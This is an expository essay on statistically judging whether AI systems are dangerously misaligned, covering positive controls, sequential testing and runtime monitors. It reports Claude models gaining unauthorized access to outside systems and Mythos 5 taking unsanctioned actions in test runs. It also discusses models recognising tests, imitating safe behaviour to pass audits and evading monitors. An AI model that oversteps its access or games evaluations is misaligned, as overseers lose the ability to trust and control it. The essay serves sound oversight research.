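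Researchers who use a positive control assume that a real dangerous system would respond to the test as the artificial one does. Artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones because they come from a short burst of training or a single instruction, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge about their own. But a research team that sets out to defeat the auditors may produce a flaw that is harder to find than one that arose by accident in training. Using controls that different teams built by different methods at least shows how much the hit rate varies.

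A small number of controls also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the miss rate. If a test catches all of k independent controls, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The likelihood ratio of a clean result can't be lower than the miss rate, since 1 − a is never more than 1. To be 95 percent sure that this ratio is below a β* of 0.45, the reviewer needs a test that has caught every one of at least six controls. For a β* of 0.01, the minimum is 299. Nobody has 299 dangerous models built in independent ways, and 299 models made with one recipe are closer to a single control.

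### Learning from real incidents

Real incidents avoid the artificiality, but there are very few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

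Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search overlooked, in which the models also had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

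If we treat the four incidents as positive controls, finding all four gives a 95 percent lower bound of only 47 percent on the scan's hit rate. Even that bound is generous, because all four happened in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider scan. Controls can still expose simple failures. The first search missed an incident because it didn't cover the right files, and planting a few test incidents at random among the transcripts might have revealed this.

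The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent (95 percent interval, 10 to 36 percent). If Mythos 5 counts as dangerous in this respect, this rate is a measured value of q1. Using it for another model assumes that a dangerous successor would misbehave about as often in the same test.

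### Two imperfect tests and no answer key

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that one can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two medical tests without a reference standard to establish who is ill. The method is to give both tests to two groups in which the disease is not equally common.

Here is an invented example with two tests of AI systems and 10,000 systems in each group:

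| Result | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the system | 2,270 | 605 |
| Only the first test does | 1,530 | 1,095 |
| Only the second test does | 830 | 545 |
| Neither does | 5,370 | 7,755 |

Each column contains three independent numbers, since the fourth follows from the total. That makes six. There are also six unknowns: the share of dangerous systems in each group, and a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each test. Solving the equations gives 40 percent dangerous systems in the first group and 10 percent in the second. The first test has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and the second has rates of 70 and 5 percent. (A second solution swaps the labels "dangerous" and "safe". We can reject it if we know that the tests flag dangerous systems more often.)

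The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently once we know whether a system is dangerous. AI systems could easily violate the second assumption, because a system that recognizes one test may well recognize the other.

Suppose that the groups really contain 80 and 20 percent dangerous systems, and that half of those systems imitate safe ones on both tests. The table would be the same. The method would count the imitators as safe and report a hit rate of 80 percent for the first test, although the true rate is 45 percent. A clean result on that test would appear to have a likelihood ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.61, which is enough to reverse the decision at a β* of 0.45. The reviewer could not detect the error from the data, because the method estimates six unknowns from six numbers, so any solution fits exactly.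 A third test would allow some checking, but not if the same systems recognize it too.

The method is more promising for judging individual actions, of which there are millions, than for judging whole systems. Anthropic's two-stage scan could not be used this way because the second stage received only the transcripts that the first had flagged. Sending a random sample of unflagged transcripts to the second stage would fill in the missing cells of the table and give some idea of how much the first stage misses.

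### Asking experts

When there are no cases to count, someone has to make a judgment, and structured methods try to make that judgment disciplined. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give ranges for several quantities, including some whose true values the organizers already know. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow on those questions get more weight on the rest. The assumption is that experts who do well on the questions with known answers will also do well on the others. This is plausible for the failure rate of a valve, where the known answers can come from other valves. It is harder to defend for hidden misalignment, because there are no confirmed cases to ask about.

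Experts should estimate separately how likely a dangerous system and a safe one would be to pass the test, so that their answers don't include a prior. Suppose that three equally credible experts put a dangerous system's chance of passing at 5, 20 and 60 percent, and agree on 90 percent for a safe one. The average for a dangerous system is 28 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.31. The most pessimistic expert's estimate alone would give 0.67. Most of the average comes from that estimate, so the reviewer should find out why the expert chose 60 percent before relying on the other two.

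### Putting a bound on the harm rate

A reviewer can sometimes do without known dangerous systems by estimating how often the system under review could be causing harm. After n trials with no harmful answers, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, a shortcut doctors call the rule of three. For 520 such trials, the exact bound is 0.57 percent, or one harmful answer in 174.

This fits the general rule for graded danger, which needs the size of the loss but not a line between dangerous and safe. Suppose users will send a million requests, each harmful answer does one unit of damage, and release is otherwise worth 10,000 units. The bound allows at most about 5,700 harmful answers, so release is better even with that many. If release were worth only 1,000 units, the reviewer would need a bound of one in 1,000, which takes 2,995 clean prompts.

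The bound covers only requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real requests from users. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real requests. The prompts may still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The bound also assumes that the system behaves in use as it does under test. Finally, counting each harmful answer as one unit of damage is a poor way to describe a catastrophe, because a single answer could be enough to cause one.

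### METR's doubts about reassuring results

Developers already combine several of these substitutes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without the company knowing. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

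METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already questioned evidence of this kind. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. These cases were in effect positive controls that the assessment had failed, but they don't give a miss rate without a count of the cases it caught.

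METR also said that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause one. If a dangerous model had a 5 percent chance of causing an incident each week, six weeks without an incident would have a likelihood ratio of 0.74, assuming that a safe model never causes one. The ratio would be closer to 1 for a dangerous model that was waiting for a rare opportunity. This evidence is also unavailable when deciding whether to release the model.

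METR returned to the subject in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but they report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

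That last doubt bears directly on the numerator. Let w be the probability that the methods cannot detect the danger at all, so that a dangerous system would get the same reassuring result as a safe one. The likelihood ratio of a reassuring result is then

LR = w + (1 − w) × (LR if the methods work)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for systems that imitate safe ones, but here w measures doubt about the methods. Suppose a reassuring result would have a ratio of 0.05 if the methods worked. The ratio is then 0.24 if w is 20 percent and 0.53 if w is 50 percent. A reviewer with a β* of 0.45 can accept a w of up to 42 percent. A regulator with a β* of 0.01 could not accept a w of even 1 percent, however reassuring the result. Repeating the assessment doesn't help, because methods that can't detect the danger will miss it every time.

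Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. In the threshold rule, limited capabilities reduce the harm from a miss, which raises β*, but they don't make the reassuring result stronger evidence. When a more capable model arrives with equally reassuring results, the main reason for calling the risk low will no longer apply.

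### Deciding with an interval

All of these methods give a range of likelihood ratios. The low end is the lowest plausible probability of the result under danger divided by the highest under safety, and the high end is the highest under danger divided by the lowest under safety. The reviewer should act if the whole range is above β* and not act if it is all below. The exact ratio matters only when β* falls inside the range, and then it is useful to work out which measurement would move the whole range to one side of β*.

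Suppose a new model completes ten runs of the UK institute's challenge without an unsanctioned action, and the reviewer wants to know whether it shares this fault with Mythos 5. A model with the fault would misbehave in 10 to 36 percent of runs. If a safe model never misbehaves, the likelihood ratio of ten clean runs is between 0.64¹⁰ (about 0.01) and 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35). With a β* of 0.45, the whole range is below the threshold, so the reviewer should release the model as far as this danger is concerned. A stricter reviewer with a β* of 0.1 can't decide yet, but 22 clean runs would be enough to release the model even if the fault appears in only 10 percent of runs.

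If safe models misbehave in up to 5 percent of runs, the top of the range after ten runs rises to 0.58, and the first reviewer can't decide either. Five more clean runs would settle the question. Running the challenge on models with a long record of good behavior might also settle it, by showing whether the 5 percent is realistic.

More runs cannot reduce some kinds of doubt. If w could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent because the new model may recognize the challenge as a test, the top of the range can never fall below 0.5, however many runs the reviewer adds. The reviewer needs evidence about w, which could come from checking whether the model behaves the same way when the task looks like ordinary work.

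If a decision is due before anyone can collect that evidence, the reviewer should average over the uncertainty, as Page recommends for an uncertain probability. This means averaging the probability of the result separately for dangerous and safe systems, then dividing the first average by the second. Suppose again that safe models never misbehave in the challenge. If every harm rate was equally plausible before the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a model with the same fault would have about a 10 percent chance of ten clean runs. With an average w of 30 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 0.37, and a reviewer with a β* of 0.45 should release the model. A reviewer who used the top of the range, 0.67, would withhold it. But the cost ratio should already include any reasons for caution, so using the worst case as well would count them twice.

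## Collecting evidence until a decision is warranted

More tests can settle a doubtful case, but fixing their number in advance is often wasteful. A reviewer may know enough to withhold a system after the first two attacks if both cause serious harm, while even ten attacks may be too few if the results conflict. Abraham Wald, whose general decision theory came up earlier, devised a test in which the results determine when to stop.

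The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes two forerunners of Wald's test. One was a two-stage scheme in which people took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and the other was a 1943 extension of that scheme to many stages. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed his test in April 1943. People used it to test military equipment during the war, and he published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

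### Two boundaries

In the sequential probability ratio test, the reviewer keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each new result. The reviewer stops and acts if the running ratio reaches an upper boundary, A, stops and clears the system if it falls to a lower boundary, B, and otherwise runs another test.

The boundaries follow from the error rates the reviewer is willing to accept. Consider all the sequences of results that end the test at the upper boundary. Each is at least A times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Adding up their probabilities gives the hit rate, 1 − b, for dangerous systems and the false-alarm rate, a, for safe ones, so

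1 − b ≥ A × a

The same argument at the lower boundary gives

b ≤ B × (1 − a)

If the running ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities, and

A = (1 − b) / a and B = b / (1 − a)

The ratio usually jumps past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. Wald's formulas are still safe to use, because the first inequality implies that the true false-alarm rate is below 1/A, and the second implies that the true miss rate is below B.

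Suppose a red-team campaign elicits harm from a dangerous system with probability 0.6 and from a safe one with probability 0.1, although such rates are hard to estimate in practice. A campaign that elicits harm multiplies the likelihood ratio by 6, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the reviewer accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 1 percent, the upper threshold A is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, and the lower threshold B is 0.01/0.95, or about 0.0105.

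Two harmful campaigns in a row raise the ratio to 36, so the reviewer acts. Six clean campaigns in a row lower it to 0.0077, so the reviewer clears the system. If one campaign causes harm, the reviewer needs at least eight clean ones to clear the system. A mixed record of clean, harm, clean, harm, harm gives ratios of 0.44, 2.7, 1.2, 7.1 and 43, and the reviewer acts after the fifth campaign.

### How long the test takes

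Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the system is dangerous, each campaign changes the log of the ratio by 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444 on average, which is 0.75. If it is safe, the average change is −0.55. Wald showed that the expected number of campaigns, times the average change per campaign, equals the expected log ratio when the test stops. Ignoring overshoot, this gives

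expected length if dangerous = [(1 − b) × ln A + b × ln B] / 0.75 = 2.91 / 0.75 ≈ 3.9

expected length if safe = [a × ln A + (1 − a) × ln B] / (−0.55) = −4.18 / −0.55 ≈ 7.6

Clearing a safe system takes longer than flagging a dangerous one, partly because the reviewer tolerates fewer misses than false alarms, and partly because a test campaign that finds no harm is weaker evidence of safety than an observed harm is of danger.

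Overshoot matters here because each result changes the ratio by a large amount. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences gives true error rates of 2.2 percent and 0.75 percent, both below the reviewer's limits. The true expected lengths are longer, at 5.1 campaigns for a dangerous system and 8.5 for a safe one. A test with a fixed number of campaigns would need 13 to stay within the same limits.

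### The optimality theorem

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with error rates no higher than those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whether the system is dangerous or safe. Wald had argued for this earlier, but he ignored overshoot.

The theorem requires that, in each state, the results are independent draws from one known probability distribution. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) treats the simplest case, a coin that is biased by the same amount towards either heads or tails. A head and a tail then cancel exactly, so the best policy is to stop when one side leads by a set number of tosses.

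*Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) points out that the test is the fastest only if one of the two assumed states is true. Suppose campaigns elicit harm from some system 31 percent of the time. On average, the log ratio then neither rises nor falls. The test takes an average of about 9.4 campaigns even before allowing for overshoot, and the reviewer acts on more than half of such systems. The test also has no maximum length, and the same paper notes that imposing one, or looking at the results only in batches, reduces the savings in sample size.

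### Boundaries around β*

Wald's boundaries depend on the chosen error rates, not on the prior or the costs, and they make sense only if β* lies between them. With a 10 percent prior and a cost ratio of 1 to 20, β* is 0.45, which is between the boundaries of 0.0105 and 19.8. If only one system in 1,000 were dangerous, β* would be about 50 at the same cost ratio. Two harms would bring the likelihood ratio to 36, which is above 19.8 but below 50, so the test would end and the reviewer would withhold a system that should be released under the threshold rule.

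A reviewer who can assign a loss to running each campaign can instead derive the boundaries from the losses. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 20, and p is the current probability of danger. Acting now has an expected loss of 1 − p, and releasing now has an expected loss of 20p. Running another campaign has an expected loss equal to the campaign's own loss plus the expected loss that remains after its result.

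Testing is most valuable when acting and releasing have the same expected loss. This happens at p* = 1/21, where each has an expected loss of 0.952. If the reviewer runs one campaign and acts only if it causes harm, false alarms contribute 0.1 × 0.952 and misses contribute 0.4 × 0.952, a total of 0.476. The campaign halves the expected loss, so it is worth running if running it adds a loss of less than 0.476.

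For cheaper campaigns the reviewer has to look several steps ahead. As Pabbaraju and colleagues note, working back from the costs to the exact boundaries is hard in general, so people often approximate them. In this example a numerical solution is easy, and for a 10 percent prior it gives:

| Cost of one campaign | Release at or below | Act at or above | Quickest release | Quickest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
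| 0.05 | 0.06 | 25 | Four clean campaigns | Two harms |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 5.1 | Three clean campaigns | One harm |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.1 | Two clean campaigns | One harm |
| 0.48 or more | 0.45 | 0.45 | Never | Withhold without testing |

As campaigns become more expensive, the two boundaries converge on β*, and the sequential test becomes the ordinary threshold rule. Changing the prior multiplies β* and both boundaries by the same factor. A reviewer with a 10 percent prior would give up testing at a lower campaign cost, about 0.22, because at that cost the starting ratio of 1 is already above the upper boundary.

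### Listeners who could wait

People can do something close to this without calculating. *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) describes an experiment in which six high-school students judged whether a faint tone was present in noise. The tone was either in all of a trial's listening intervals or in none. After each interval, a student could say yes, say no or ask to hear another, up to ten. Students lost 1 point for each interval they heard, gained 30 for a correct answer and lost 30 for a wrong one.

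The students saved a lot of time by listening only until they were ready to decide. When the tone was present on half of the trials, one group of three reached a d′ of about 2.8 after an average of 4.1 intervals. With a fixed number of intervals they would have needed about 10, an estimate extrapolated from trials with only six. The other group needed 3.2 intervals instead of about 5.5. Wald's theory predicts that the number of intervals should fall by about half.

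The group whose d′ grew more slowly had practiced answering yes or no after a single interval, while the other group had rated how likely a tone was on a four-point scale. On trials with six intervals, the rating group's d′ grew about as fast as it would if they were multiplying likelihood ratios. The yes-or-no group may have reduced each interval to a yes or a no and then combined those answers. The evidence is weak because each group had only three people, but Swets and Birdsall say that a repeat of the experiment showed the same difference. Graders of AI tests may lose information in the same way if they record only "harmful" or "harmless" for each campaign.

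The students also accepted weaker evidence after the third to fifth interval. That is roughly what the best policy requires when observation time is limited, because the observer must eventually decide on the evidence available. But they had a consistent bias, waiting about one interval longer before saying no than before saying yes, even when a tone was as likely to be present as absent.

### Testing AI systems in stages

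Sequential tests suit AI evaluation because each trial of an agent can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an update has reduced an agent's pass rate from 90 to 80 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent. It reports that a fixed-size test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54 trials in both cases, which is still only about half the fixed number.

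Many newer methods keep only the upper boundary. Suppose the reviewer acts if the ratio ever reaches 20. The argument that produced the first inequality still applies, so a safe system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering action, however long the testing lasts. Statisticians call this guarantee "anytime-valid", because the reviewer can look at the results after every trial and stop for any reason, such as running out of money. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

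Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. The auditor looks for a failure mode, defined as a group that makes up at least 5 percent of inputs and on which the system's accuracy is below a target. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the failure was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

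Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, the weaker auditors often failed to find a system's failure mode and so passed the system. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust. They also prove that no test of this kind can usefully end in a pass before the auditor has run a number of trials fixed in advance, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something on the next trial.

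Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The developer stops testing when the bound is low enough. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Getting the bound below 10 percent took 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheap automatic grader did most of the labeling, the developer needed only 896 reliable labels but had to run 8,943 sessions.

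The bound counts a new way of crashing a program the same as a new way of deleting a company's database, so it does not establish whether the system is dangerous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an extremely rare failure can do unlimited damage.

### Watching a system at work

A monitor can apply the same reasoning while a system is producing an answer. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents that work through a task in steps. After each step, another model scores the work so far. E-valuator then estimates how many times more probable the whole sequence of scores is if the run will end in a wrong answer than if it will end in a right one, and raises an alarm if this ratio is high enough.

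On a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 percent, the method caught 78 percent of failing runs and flagged 31 percent of successful ones. With the raw scores, it caught 84 percent of failing runs but flagged 60 percent of successful ones. On a set of math problems, stopping the flagged runs early kept 86 percent of the agent's original accuracy while using 84 percent of the computing.

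A simpler monitor can do about as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm the first time the latest safety score drops below a single cutoff, which they set using labeled examples. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems, harmful answers and conversations in which people tried to provoke a model. On mathematics, the E-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions but caught them later than the simple cutoff, which raised its alarms about halfway through. The simple cutoff caught the most harmful answers, and one version of E-valuator caught the most in the hostile conversations.

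This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which assumes that the reviewer knows both distributions. E-valuator has to estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each step from limited data. The speed comparison may also make the simple cutoff look better than it is, because Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the failures that each monitor caught. A monitor that eventually catches some difficult cases will have a longer average delay than one that misses them.

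The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all of the harmful answers, where the scoring model had trained on similar data, but less than 80 percent of the hostile conversations, where the scorer was a general-purpose safety model. On the mathematics problems, replacing the outside scorer with the model's own confidence in its words cut the share of failures caught from over 90 percent to about 50 percent, at a permitted false-alarm rate of around 30 percent.

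Most of these guarantees limit false alarms, but a reviewer of dangerous systems usually worries more about misses. Schirmer and colleagues also set their cutoff to limit the miss rate, and say that no existing monitor of language models does this. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that swapping the two hypotheses in their method would limit misses too. Limiting misses requires labeled examples of unsafe behavior. Under one of Schirmer and colleagues' formulas, guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1 percent requires at least 99 examples, even if the monitor misses none of them. Collecting that many is feasible for wrong answers to math problems but much harder for an AI system's attempts to escape human control.

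### Dependent results and unknown rates

Counting related results as independent overstates the evidence here, as it does with reworded benchmark prompts. Six clean campaigns that all use the same failed trick have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.44. A reviewer who treats them as independent calculates a ratio of 0.0077 and clears the system on very little evidence.

The remedy is to calculate the likelihood ratio for each result given all the earlier ones. Multiplying these ratios gives the correct overall ratio, and the limits on the error rates still hold. E-valuator does something similar by considering the whole sequence of scores. But the formula for the test's expected length no longer applies when results depend on earlier ones, and *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two boundaries is then generally not the best one.

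The limit on false alarms holds as long as the reviewer knows how safe systems behave, even if the assumed harm rate for dangerous systems is wrong. The limit on misses can fail if that rate is wrong. Suppose the reviewer sets the miss rate at 1 percent, assuming that campaigns elicit harm from a dangerous system 60 percent of the time. If the true rate for a particular dangerous system is only 20 percent, the test will clear more than four in five such systems.

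A reviewer who does not know the rate can again average over plausible rates or, as Zhou and colleagues do, estimate it before each new test from the results so far. Both approaches preserve the limit on false alarms, but neither can guarantee a low miss rate against a system that almost never shows its dangerous behavior during testing.

### Systems that change

A system may change during testing because its developer updates it or adds safeguards. Li and colleagues note that if the probability of failure could change arbitrarily between trials, no stopping rule could work, since past results would not help predict the next one. Their method works because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more of them. A dangerous system that knows Wald's rule would have to behave well for only six campaigns to be judged safe.

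Change is even more likely after release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, its tools, its users' requests and the rules for refusing them among the things that can drift, and recommends methods for detecting change. In the running example, suppose a system is safe for 20 clean campaigns and then becomes dangerous. After those 20 campaigns, a monitor with only an upper boundary has a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 11 million, and would need more than 25 further campaigns on average to raise an alarm. A monitor that resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would need about four.

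The drawback of resetting is that even a safe system will eventually cause a false alarm if the monitor runs long enough. The designer can limit how often false alarms happen on average, but can no longer guarantee a low probability of ever having one.

### Harm done while waiting

Another observation takes time and money in a laboratory, but after release it may harm someone. When a system is dangerous, Wald's test runs for an average of 5.1 campaigns before the reviewer acts, and 60 percent of those campaigns cause harm, for an average of about three harms. If these are real incidents, the loss assigned to each observation should include them. The expected loss from waiting then rises with the probability that the system is dangerous, which lowers the upper boundary.

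*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) bounds this damage. Its monitor averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible harm rates. It limits false alarms even if the episodes' results depend on one another, as long as a safe system's harm rate never rises above a stated level. Before the alarm, there can be more harmful episodes than that level would produce, and the allowed excess grows with the square root of the monitoring period. Over 10,000 episodes, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the bound allows about 250 extra harmful episodes, which might be acceptable if the harm is a rude answer but not if it is a cyberattack.

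The reviewer may also learn of a harm long after it happened. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes using anytime-valid methods to judge whether there is enough evidence to oversee a system while the true outcomes are still unknown, and notes that nobody had yet applied them to this problem. If confirming a data theft takes a month, even a perfect stopping rule acts a month late. For a harm that is unacceptable even once, the monitor has to watch for an earlier sign, such as an attempt that a safeguard blocked.
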